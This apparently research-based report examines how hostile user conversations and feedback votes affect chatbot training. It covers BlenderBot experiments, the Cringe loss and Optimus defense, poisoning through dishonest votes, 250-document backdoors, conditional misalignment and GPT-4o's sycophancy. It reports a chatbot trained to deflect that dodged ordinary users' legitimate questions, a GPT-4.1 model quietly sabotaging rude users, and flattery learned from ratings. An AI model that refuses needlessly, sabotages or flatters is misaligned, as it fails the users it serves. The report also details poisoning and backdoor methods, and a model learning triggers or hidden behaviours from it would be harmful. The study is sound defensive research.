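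The second stage made the chatbot more polite. In a 90-million-weight version, it cut the share of unsafe replies from 17.8% to 9.5% in response to Reddit messages and from 12.1% to 1.6% in response to friendly small talk. Roller and colleagues warned that hostile users could still provoke unsafe replies, because models of this kind tend to copy the text they are given.

However, a polite chatbot isn't necessarily hard to corrupt, and the comparison with DD-BART doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. BlenderBot is almost three times as large. DD-BART had also trained on clean conversations, though they weren't chosen for empathy. The retraining differed as well. Based on the batch sizes that Weeks and colleagues report, DD-BART went through about 16 times as many updates, each at one-seventh of the learning rate. BlenderBot's friendly users were copies of BlenderBot, so most of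 its new training data resembled what it would have written anyway. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap. To isolate the effect of the empathetic conversations, researchers would have to retrain two copies of the same model, only one of which had already trained on those conversations.

The protection also has limits. At an injection rate of 30%, an attempt to tie abuse to a harmless word led BlenderBot to give toxic replies to only 2.2% of messages containing that word. The figure rose to 99.5% when the hostile program used more repetitive abuse.

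Cheruvu and colleagues also trained the same three chatbots on data in which 10% of the replies were harmful without necessarily being rude, for instance because they agreed with a hateful statement, stereotyped a group or ignored signs that someone might hurt themselves. On messages meant to draw out such replies, BlenderBot's rate of harmful replies rose from 13% to 70%, while BART reached 80% and LLaMA-2-Chat 60%. BlenderBot had lost most of its advantage over BART, even though its earlier training had included responding to people's feelings.

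### Filtering the log and replacing bad replies

The obvious remedy is to remove toxic examples before training. At an injection rate of 30%, this cut DD-BART's rate of toxic replies from 22% to zero for friendly messages and from 61% to 6% for toxic messages. BlenderBot's rate for toxic messages fell from 40% to 2%.

These results overstate how well the filter works, because Weeks and colleagues filtered the log with the same classifier they used to measure toxicity. Any type of abuse it failed to recognize would have stayed in the log and gone uncounted in the results. Filtering with Google's Perspective API, a moderation service, is a fairer test. Both chatbots trained on a log filtered this way still gave toxic replies to about 11% of toxic messages. That was at a stricter setting than recommended; the recommended setting caught only 17% of the abuse. Disguised wording made every filter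 they tried less effective.

Cheruvu and colleagues repeated the disguised version of the attack on DD-BART, using the original code and data. Toxic messages drew toxic replies 55% of the time, close to the original 57%. Filtering both the log and the chatbot's replies lowered the rate to 18%, as it had the first time. Several people, including Cheruvu, worked on both studies, so the second study shows that the result is repeatable but isn't an independent check.

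The paper's own defense, Optimus, reduced the rate to 0.6%, and the rate for non-toxic messages from 14% to 0.02%. It also starts with a filter, but instead of deleting each flagged reply, it replaces it with either a stock phrase or a considerate answer written by another model. Preference tuning then makes the replacement more likely and the toxic original less likely.

Replacing the replies helps because it provides examples of responding well to hostility, which the abusive log lacks. In the tests on LLaMA-2-Chat, the best filter on its own only lowered the toxic share from 51% to 28%. Training on considerate replacements lowered it to 7%, and the preference tuning lowered it to 1%. The method can also work with a poor filter, though not for every kind of harmful reply. When Cheruvu and colleagues made the filter miss 85% of one kind of harmful reply, the final rate stayed near or below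 that of a chatbot trained on clean data for two of the three kinds they tried. For the third kind, replies that agree with hateful statements, the final rate was still 46%.

### What carries over to current assistants

The biggest difference between the experiment and the usual training of assistants is the loss mask. Developers normally exclude the human turns from the loss, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for the language model Mellum 2. The figures in the first table therefore don't apply to assistants trained this way. Weeks and colleagues could have tested the usual method on the chatbots' answers to the abuse, which were also in the logs, but they dropped those turns before training.

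The models' age and size matter less than one might expect. LLaMA-2-Chat was 50 times as large as BART and had gone through safety training, yet it was the worst of the three at answering toxic messages after training on openly offensive replies. Size and earlier safety training are therefore not enough to protect a model. The comparison doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable, because Cheruvu and colleagues retrained LLaMA-2-Chat with a different technique.

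Toxicity is also a narrow measure. The GPT-4.1 model that sabotaged rude users did so in a friendly tone, so a classifier that detects insults would probably not have flagged it.

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked at personality more directly. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on short, popular tweets, gave it ordinary instruction training, and then had it take a multiple-choice personality test. Its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 out of 100. The score also rose to 39.7 in a control version trained on long tweets that nobody had liked or shared, but to only 29.4 in a version trained on an even mix of the two. The researchers chose the tweets for popularity and length, not abuse. Training on what people write online can evidently shift such scores a lot, but the shifts are too erratic to show what abusive text in particular would do.

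Finally, the users were simulated. Weeks and colleagues considered a test with real people impractical and ethically doubtful, and they acknowledge that they don't know how using simulated users affected the attacks. Their hostile program never calmed down, apologized or explained what had gone wrong, as an angry customer might. Training on real conversations can also make a model's replies to hostile messages more toxic. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), a model fine-tuned on Reddit conversations wrote toxic replies to between 8% and 10% of toxic messages, while the original model wrote none. That comparison covered only 128 messages, all of them toxic, so it can't show whether replies to polite people would have changed too.

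## BlenderBot 3x, a model trained on real hostile conversations

Meta has trained a chatbot on conversations with real users, a large share of them hostile, and published the logs and results. The retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave polite people better replies than its predecessor had. But Meta had prepared the logs carefully. In smaller experiments with less careful preparation, training a model to copy what users wrote made it worse, and a first attempt at teaching it to stay polite under attack made it evasive with everyone.

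### Who talked to BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3 went online on 5 August 2022, on a public website where any adult in the United States could talk to it. It had 175 billion weights, could search the internet, and kept notes on what a person had told it. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, explain what was wrong with it, and untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches, so its weights stayed fixed while people were chatting.

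The chatbot's offensive replies caused controversy within days (Fortune, 2022). Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded in a note added to the launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022). She called the replies painful to see but defended public testing. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and users who gave feedback had flagged 0.11% of the replies as inappropriate.

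The logs that Xu and colleagues eventually released hold more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 ratings. Their experiments use the 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the website's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, so one flagged message was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20. Adversarial conversations made up 26% of the total and contained 29% of all user messages. (The paper's summary gives a figure of about 30% of participants.) The researchers admit that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary, and at 1% almost half of the conversations would count as adversarial.

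Paid raters judged 10% of the user messages in a sample inappropriate. That is far more hostility than Zeng and colleagues estimated in their logs, though the two studies measured different things. Publicity probably explains part of it. The users Meta had attracted with a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less adversarial. After the press coverage, many people came to talk about divisive politics, or about Facebook and its chief executive.

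The raters judged 0.59% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones (one passage of the paper gives 2.2%). The same weights produced both sets of replies, so the difference is the temporary effect of hostile text on the next reply and not a change in disposition. The model on its own would presumably have done worse, because the website replaced any reply that its classifier judged unsafe and changed the subject when a user's message looked unsafe.

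Hostile users were fairly honest raters. When a user in an ordinary conversation gave a reply a thumbs-up, the paid raters agreed that it was good 92% of the time. In adversarial conversations they agreed 81% of the time, and part of that gap exists because the replies there were worse to begin with.

### How the Cringe loss works

Ordinary fine-tuning can only make a reply more likely. With logs like these, a developer also wants to make some replies less likely, and Meta used a method called the Cringe loss for this. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, train on good replies in the usual way. For each word of a bad reply, they take the handful of words that the model currently considers most likely in that position, leave out the bad word, and draw one of the others at random as an alternative. The loss for that word is

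$$\ell = \log\left(1 + \frac{p(\text{bad word})}{p(\text{alternative})}\right)$$

If the model gives the bad word 20 times the probability of the alternative, the loss is about 3. The loss falls to 0.7 when the two are equally likely and to only 0.05 when the bad word is 20 times less likely, so further training has little effect on it. An older method only lowers the bad word's probability, and the probability it frees up can go to rare or nonsensical words. The Cringe loss shifts that probability toward a word that was already plausible under the model.

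The training can run in rounds, in which the improved model writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the model trains on those as well. Adolphs and colleagues tried this on a version of BlenderBot with 400 million weights, using toxic comments from Wikipedia as test messages. The share of safe replies rose from 59.4% to 94.5% after one round and to 99.9% after further training on the model's own labeled replies. The classifier that scored the test had also labeled the training replies, which inflates the result, but a check with Google's Perspective API also showed an improvement. When one test message called somebody a pig, the original model replied that this had made it laugh. The retrained model replied that it was sorry the person felt that way and offered to talk.

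The method depends on accurate labels, and its inventors warn that some users will give wrong feedback on purpose. Meta therefore trained a reward model to label every reply in the logs as good or bad, rather than relying on users' ratings alone. A reward model trained on about 94,000 user ratings agreed with paid raters 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on only 23,000 ratings by paid raters reached 88.8%. The final reward model was trained on both kinds of rating and existing collections of safe and unsafe messages. This lowered its general accuracy by about a point but raised its accuracy at telling safe from unsafe messages to 98.2%.

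### Comparing ways to use the logs

To compare methods with less compute, Xu and colleagues used a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion weights. They kept its original training data in every run and added the logs in different ways. They then measured the share of its replies that the reward model classified as good, and how much its wording overlapped with replies that lab members had written for the same conversations.

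| Added to the training data | Replies scored as good | Overlap with expert replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Other public conversation data | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All human turns | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All model turns | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Model turns that users had rated | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Model turns labeled by a reward model trained on user ratings alone | 89.5% | 16.8 |
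| Only the good model turns, as labeled by the full reward model | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Good and bad model turns, as labeled by the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

The second row is a control. Adding conversation data from elsewhere didn't help, so the later gains must come from these logs or from the labels.

Copying the human turns lowered both measures. The same method had done a lot of damage in the experiments with simulated abusers. But hostility can't explain the whole drop. Even in ordinary conversations, the paid raters found only 75% of user messages good, against 86% of the chatbot's replies, because people often ignored what the chatbot had just told them or wandered off topic. Copying friendly users might therefore have lowered the score too. Xu and colleagues didn't train a version on the friendly users only, and they didn't report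 whether the version that copied everyone became more abusive.

Adding all of the model's own turns to the training data changed very little. This fits the argument that weight updates cancel out when a model trains on its own unselected replies, but only roughly, because the 3-billion-parameter model was learning largely from the replies of a larger version.

The users' own ratings raised the score only slightly, and the overlap with expert replies fell to the lowest value in the table. Users had rated fewer than 5% of the replies, so the model had little to learn from. A reward model trained on the same ratings could label all the other replies, and that alone brought the score to 89.5%.

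The paper gives two different scores for the second round, 94.5% in the table and 90.4% in the text. The table is almost certainly right. The text presents the second round as the best result, but 90.4% is also the score after the first round, so somebody probably copied the number from the wrong row. The overlap figure, 17.76, is the same in both places.

The high scores in the last rows are somewhat suspect, whichever number is correct, because the full reward model both labeled the training data and graded the result. The chatbot may partly have learned to write replies that this model scores highly. The overlap with expert replies, which is measured without the reward model, rose only from 16.5 to 17.8.

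### The full-size model

Xu and colleagues then gave the 175-billion-weight model three rounds of this training. They had each version reply to 213 conversations that contained nothing unsafe, and people judged the replies. The raters found 85.3% of the original model's replies good, compared with 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. On the live website, where people rate few replies, the share with a thumbs-up rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, and the share with a thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%.

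So a model can train on logs in which more than a quarter of the conversations are adversarial and become nicer to friendly people. It matters, though, that Meta threw out the good-rated examples from any user who had sent something unsafe. From those users' conversations, BlenderBot 3x trained only on the chatbot's bad replies, using the Cringe loss to make such replies less likely.

The result also doesn't show whether the hostile conversations helped or hurt. To find out, Meta would have needed a second model retrained only on the friendly conversations, and its comparison included no such model. Other researchers could run a small version of this test, because the public release by Xu and colleagues includes a subset that excludes all users who ever triggered the safety classifier.

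### Using hostile conversations to teach politeness

The same paper has a more surprising use for the hostile logs. In a separate set of experiments with the smaller model, Xu and colleagues tested replies in four kinds of conversation, from entirely safe to very hostile. This table shows the two extremes, along with the general quality score from before:

| Version of the model | Quality score | Safe replies, friendly conversations | Safe replies, most hostile conversations |
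|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Trained on labeled turns | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Also pushes down unsafe replies | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| Also learns one fixed deflection | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Also learns varied deflections | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied deflections, discouraged in safe conversations | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

The test that produced the 64.2% was much harder than the adversarial conversations on the website, where 2.4% of replies were inappropriate. The test's most hostile conversations were ones in which the chatbot had already given a bad reply, and the test ran with the website's filter switched off.

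Training on labeled turns made the model better in general but no safer in hostile conversations. Its safety percentage there fell from 64.2% to 59.8%, but the drop may be due to chance. All the safety percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test conversations of each kind, and a four-point gap isn't unusual at that sample size. The lack of improvement is more informative, since safety was part of what the reward model scored. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward model also weighed many other qualities and labeled some unsafe replies good.

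Using the Cringe loss to make unsafe replies specifically less likely didn't work either. The model often became incoherent, probably because it learned what to avoid when someone was hostile but had too few examples of what to write instead.

Replacing the chatbot's unsafe replies did work. The researchers found these replies in the logs, kept the conversation leading up to each one, and trained the model to respond with a polite deflection instead: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" Safety in the most hostile conversations rose to over 99%. Cheruvu and colleagues later based their defense, Optimus, on the same kind of replacement.

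The effect of the hostile text in these examples depends on what the developer trains the model to copy. Copying a user's insult teaches the model to insult people, and copying an angry reply teaches it to retaliate. Training it on a calm reply to the same insult makes a calm reply more likely when someone writes something similar.

The classifier that produced the 99% safety score had also picked out the unsafe replies to replace, so abuse that it can't detect would be missing from both the training and the score.

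After Meta trained that classifier on labeled examples from the website's logs, its score at recognizing unsafe messages there rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The comparison is biased against the old classifier, because any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. On one older test of adversarial messages, the new classifier scored lower than the old one (79 against 86).

### The cost in needless deflections

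With the single fixed deflection, the quality score fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. A deflection is usually a poor reply, so deflecting hostile users would lower the score somewhat, but the drop is too large for that to be the only cause. Only 29% of the chatbot's messages in the logs came from adversarial conversations. If the test data had a similar mix, and every reply to a hostile user failed while the others stayed as good as before, the score would still be about 64%. The model must have been deflecting many ordinary users too. Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusion and thought that one sentence, repeated so often in the training data, was too easy to produce and too loosely connected to what came before it.

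This is the paper's clearest case of hostile conversations changing how a model treats everyone else. The model changed the subject, which would have made it useless to a person asking about their hamster. A toxicity test would still have given it a perfect score, because changing the subject is always safe.

Two changes fixed most of this. First, the researchers varied the deflections and made each one mention something from the latest message, so the model could learn to connect the topic with the reply. This brought the quality score back up to 87.7%. Then they added safe conversations in which a deflection was the bad reply, and used the Cringe loss to discourage it there. The score returned to 90.4%, the same as without any deflection training, and safety stayed above 99%. The overlap with expert replies ended slightly lower, at 17.2 compared with 17.5, so the training may still make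 replies slightly worse. Xu and colleagues didn't count needless deflections directly.

They also didn't ask whether deflecting was the right reply to a hostile user. Someone who writes "I asked for yes or no, you idiot" needs a yes or a no. A chatbot that suggests talking about something else passes the safety test without helping the person, who will probably get angrier. Some heated subjects also matter, and Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained to avoid controversy may also avoid serious conversations about injustice.

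Meta AI acknowledged at the launch that avoiding sensitive topics could make the chatbot seem off-topic, and it accepted duller conversation for the sake of safety. It had trained deflections into BlenderBot 2 but switched to a separate filter for BlenderBot 3 after the filter did better in its tests, according to Shuster and colleagues. The account of the full-size BlenderBot 3x describes training on labeled turns and doesn't mention deflections, so the results above are for the smaller model.

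### How assistants are trained now

BlenderBot was a companion for small talk, and developers of today's assistants normally don't train on users' messages. The lessons about the model's replies remain more relevant, though developers now have other ways to apply them.

Training now usually compares two replies to the same message instead of labeling each one good or bad. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) already described such pairs as the more popular approach and adapted the Cringe loss to use them. With the same human ratings, the new version won 54.7% of comparisons against a reference model, while the old one won 47.7%. Pairs are attractive for hostile conversations because they show the model both a bad answer to an insult and a better one. The model lacked the better answer when Meta only made unsafe replies less likely.

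Some of the same researchers at Meta have also stopped using the logged replies. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept only the user messages from WildChat and had a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, write new replies. When a user had complained, the model rewrote its reply to address the complaint, and training then favored the rewrite over the original. The man who wanted a yes or no would get one, and his rudeness would do no harm as long as the rewrite ignored it.

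A bad complaint can still produce a bad rewrite. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original response, and filtered the rest for quality. Without these checks, training improved the model by only about 3 points on their two evaluations, compared with 23 and 18 points with them. They blame harmful feedback, vague requests, and users who contradicted themselves, among other things, so the gap can't be attributed to hostility alone.

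OpenAI has addressed the cost of needless refusals more directly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how safe. An unsafe reply with *s* = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A stock deflection might have a perfect safety score but a helpfulness of 0.1, so it earns 0.1, while a safe reply that actually deals with the problem might earn 0.8. Meta had to add special examples to stop its model from deflecting friendly users. Here the penalty is built into the reward, and it applies to rude users as well. A refusal can still score well if it explains itself and offers an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in this direction, away from bare refusals. OpenAI's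 tests covered requests for dangerous or otherwise restricted material, however, and not insults, so they don't show how well the method keeps a model helpful under abuse.

Hostile conversations have become harder to find in some public data. The standard release of WildChat's largest version contains 3.2 million conversations, and its makers removed another 1.54 million as toxic, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). The removed conversations were about a third of the total. Removing them keeps a model from copying any bad replies they contain, but it also removes hostile messages that a developer could have paired with good replies.

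## Votes cast by one user, and how few bad examples are enough

Hostile users rated BlenderBot's replies fairly honestly. Someone who wants to change a model would rate dishonestly, and can do so politely by asking a question, waiting for the reply they want, and pressing thumbs-up. In experiments on small models, a few hundred such votes changed which answer a model gave on one subject, or how it wrote one kind of code. Nobody has shown that such votes can change a model's general disposition.

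### How votes move the odds of a reply

Preference tuning makes the replies people preferred more likely and the ones they rejected less likely. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same message. Let O be the model's current odds of giving the preferred reply rather than the rejected one, and O₀ the same odds before tuning began. The loss for the pair is

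$$\ell = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{O_0}{O}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where β is a positive number, often about 0.1, that controls how closely the model stays to its original behavior. With β at 0.1 the loss starts at 0.69. It rises to 0.85 if the rejected reply gains ground until the odds are a twentieth of what they were, and falls to 0.55 if the odds grow 20-fold. Training reduces the loss, so it moves probability from the rejected reply to the preferred one.

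The formula doesn't account for whether the preferred reply is true. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, and that each vote for the false answer multiplies its odds by 1.05 (an invented figure). The model gives the false answer 8% of the time after 10 votes, 19% after 30, 50% after 60, and 87% after 100. In practice, each vote has slightly less effect than the one before, because the updates shrink as the loss falls. Votes for the correct answer would lower the false answer's odds, but if the subject is obscure, there may not be any.

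Users can't write the model's replies, but their votes select among them, so the training updates to its weights no longer cancel out.

Thumbs-up buttons usually produce ratings of single replies rather than comparisons between two. A related method, KTO, trains on these ratings by making replies with a thumbs-up more likely than they were in the original model and replies with a thumbs-down less likely.

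### What votes implanted in two small models

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested how much a dishonest voter could do with these methods. Their attacker, who can only send messages and rate the replies, first gets the model to choose roughly at random between an ordinary reply and a false or harmful one, then upvotes the bad reply whenever it appears. The first step also works on newer models, and GPT-5 produced the unwanted reply 43% of the time. Hillel and colleagues tested the second step, retraining, on two open models with 7 billion weights each, and mainly report results for one of them, Zephyr.

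They simulated the votes and mixed them with ordinary feedback from a public collection. In the standard setup, 200 of 2,000 ratings came from the attacker. The votes favored one of three things: the claim that a made-up animal called a wag exists, false financial news, or code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. The researchers then tested the retrained model without the attacker's instructions, both on questions with two answers to choose from and on questions it had to answer freely. This table shows how often it gave the answer the attacker wanted after KTO training:

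| What the votes favored | Two answers to choose from | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The made-up animal | 65% (5% before) | Back to the original answer |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Back to the original answer |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The right-hand column is closer to how people use a chatbot, and in that setting the model mostly did not adopt the false claims. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were dishonest, it reverted to what it had learned before. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were dishonest, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. One person would struggle to cast 5,000 votes, let alone half of all the votes a company collects.

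Some of the multiple-choice results are also weaker evidence than they seem. A simpler version of the attack raised the rate for the made-up animal from 5% to 51%, but a model guessing at random between two answers would score 50%. The votes weakened the model's preference for the truth, but they may not have made it believe in wags. The 53% on insecure code is similarly close to chance. The attack also trained the model on choices between two given statements, so a test in that format is about the easiest place for the effect to appear.

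DPO was less vulnerable than KTO. The attack produced the false answer in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of free answers, though it is unclear from the paper whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which seems inconsistent with KTO's 51% and 65%.

The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* describes the effect of a single user as "persistent, system-wide changes to model behavior". This description seems fair for insecure code, at least in models of this size, but it is too strong for invented facts.

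### Facts, habits and character

The attack worked best on code, the one case where the model already knew both options. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to overwrite what it knows with a new concept. If so, votes are better at changing habits than at implanting facts. Dispositions are much more like habits, so they would be easier to change than facts.

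Still, the habit was limited to one topic. It affected everyone who asked for a certain kind of program, so it meets part of the definition of a disposition. The researchers checked the model's general abilities with a short test of knowledge and reasoning, and its score barely changed. They didn't check whether it had become less honest, less patient or more willing to help with something harmful on other subjects, so the experiment doesn't show a change in the model's character.

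A voter could try to change a model's manner more directly by rewarding curt replies on every subject. This would be harder than promoting wags, because manner is part of every reply and the attacker would be competing with everyone who gave a friendly reply a thumbs-up.

People sometimes reward bad behavior in real conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged case in which a user responded positively after a jailbreak worked. The user may just have been pleased with the result, but a program that turns reactions into training scores would still count the praise as a vote.

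### Spam filters and the power of one voter

Spam filters learned from their users long before chatbots did, and people attacked them in much the same way. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment that added common English words to spam. Filters trained on it began to treat those words as suspicious, and the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a popular filter useless with 101 messages, about 1% of its training set, each containing tens of thousands of words. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defenses against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammers had also used the feedback button to report huge numbers of their own messages to Gmail as "not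 spam", with at least four large attempts in a few months. He doesn't say how far the attempts succeeded.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, comparing each retrained filter with the previous one, and releasing it only if it passes a fixed set of test cases. These measures would also apply to chatbots. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* cast at least a hundred votes about the same subject, so even a generous cap per account would have blocked most of them, unless the attacker opened more accounts.

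Theoretical work also suggests that other voters can't be relied on to outweigh a dishonest one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the finished model to suit their own tastes. It proves that under one existing method of combining ratings, a single rater who exaggerates can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, the rater pretends to care intensely about a feature of the replies that nobody, including the rater, actually cares about. Since no one else has an opinion on that feature, the exaggeration decides the outcome.

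That is a worst case, not a prediction, and the proof assumes that each rater's preferences follow a simple formula. But the situation resembles the one with the made-up animal, where the attacker was the only person voting on the subject.

Their remedy is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median. If nine raters give a feature a score of 1 and a tenth gives it −100, the average is −9.1 but the median is still 1. Under further assumptions, this leaves raters with little reason to lie, and the result approaches the best one for the group as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. However, they also proved that any method that completely removes the incentive to lie can, in the worst case, give *k* raters only 1/*k* of the best achievable benefit. A median over accounts also offers little protection if one person controls most of the accounts.

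### Does the share or the number of bad examples matter?

Where to set a cap on votes depends on whether the damage grows with the number of dishonest votes or with their share of the collection. Two hundred dishonest votes are 10% of a collection of 2,000 and 0.01% of a collection of 2 million. A large company can mostly ignore them if the damage depends on their share, but they are just as dangerous in the larger collection if it depends on their number.

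Most earlier researchers described attacks by the share of the data that was bad, and some results supported this. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment on preference data in which an attack meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the data was bad.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. To create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a trigger does, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set. Each document began normally, continued with a trigger phrase,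 and ended in gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models then produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning, which is closer to what happens with conversation logs, followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of bad examples, even when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *LLM Hypnosis* has a similar result for votes. With 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the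 time, up from 34% before the attack.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behavior, and notes that earlier work found some harmful behaviors harder to implant than gibberish.

### Why a trigger differs from a change in temperament

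A backdoor probably depends on the number of bad examples, rather than their share of the training data, because clean text doesn't contain the trigger. The model reads 250 documents in which gibberish follows the trigger and none in which ordinary text does. Adding a billion clean documents wouldn't change that. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary votes do little to cancel dishonest ones because they are mostly about other things.

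A change in temperament has to show up in replies to ordinary messages, and ordinary training data is full of examples of how to answer those. Suppose a training set contains 250 rude replies to polite questions. If the set has 1,000 replies to polite questions in total, a model that learned the proportions would be rude to one polite user in four. If it has 100,000, the model would be rude to one in 400. The outcome here depends on the share of bad examples, not just their number. The chatbots that Weeks and colleagues retrained became more toxic toward friendly people as the injection rate rose, but the log stayed the same size, so the number of insults rose along with their share and the result can't separate the two effects.

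So the finding about 250 documents suggests that a small group could attach some behavior to a phrase nobody else uses. It doesn't mean that 250 angry users could make a model's general manner worse.

Many cases fall between a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase and one that misbehaves generally. In these cases, the cue is something ordinary people might write. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary helpful chat and code with undisclosed security holes. When trained on the insecure code alone, these models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Mixing in the chat data seemed to prevent this. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave such answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions and GPT-4.1 to fewer than 2.1%.

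The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o now gave harmful answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 31% of the time.

This result doesn't fit the simple count in my example of the snappish replies, which would predict a lot of trouble on ordinary questions at a share of 90%. That is probably because the bad examples here were all about code and the good ones were all chat, so the training data separated the two. In my example, the bad and good replies answer the same sort of message, so nothing separates them.

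The cue can be an everyday topic. In another of their experiments, 20% of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o answered general questions normally. But when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the trip was a road trip.

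An insult could work as a cue in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this, but the model that learned from stories about insulted advisers behaved as if an insult were a cue.

Adding good data can make such a conditional habit stronger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to name birds. In 600 examples, the user was called Michael and the answer was a bird name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. After training on these examples alone, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to general questions from Michael. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with other names got bird names still in use. It stayed low for users with other names.

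Their explanation is that the first 600 examples are ambiguous, because the old-fashioned answers could go with the name Michael or with questions about birds. The added examples rule out the birds. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for how much of the trait the model shows when the trigger is present:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p is the number of bad examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones. The constants a and c describe how readily the model links the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values they chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 bad examples alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 100 bad examples, L stays near 6% however much clean data there is, so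 the formula also accounts for the need for a minimum number of bad examples. It doesn't explain why a large enough set of bad examples sometimes works without any clean data, as in one of their experiments.

Testing a suspicious batch of conversations by itself can give a developer a false sense of safety. The batch may have almost no effect until it is mixed with thousands of similar, harmless conversations, and even then the effect may appear only in tests that include the cue.

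## GPT-4o and the pull of user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI thought training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. It didn't blame hostile users or organized voting. If ordinary people can make a model more flattering by rewarding replies they like, angry people who do the same might make it more submissive well before they make it rude.

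### What OpenAI changed

On 29 April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while adjusting the model's default personality. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Three days later, OpenAI explained the training in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The weight of each signal affects how the model learns to respond. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also made other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data.

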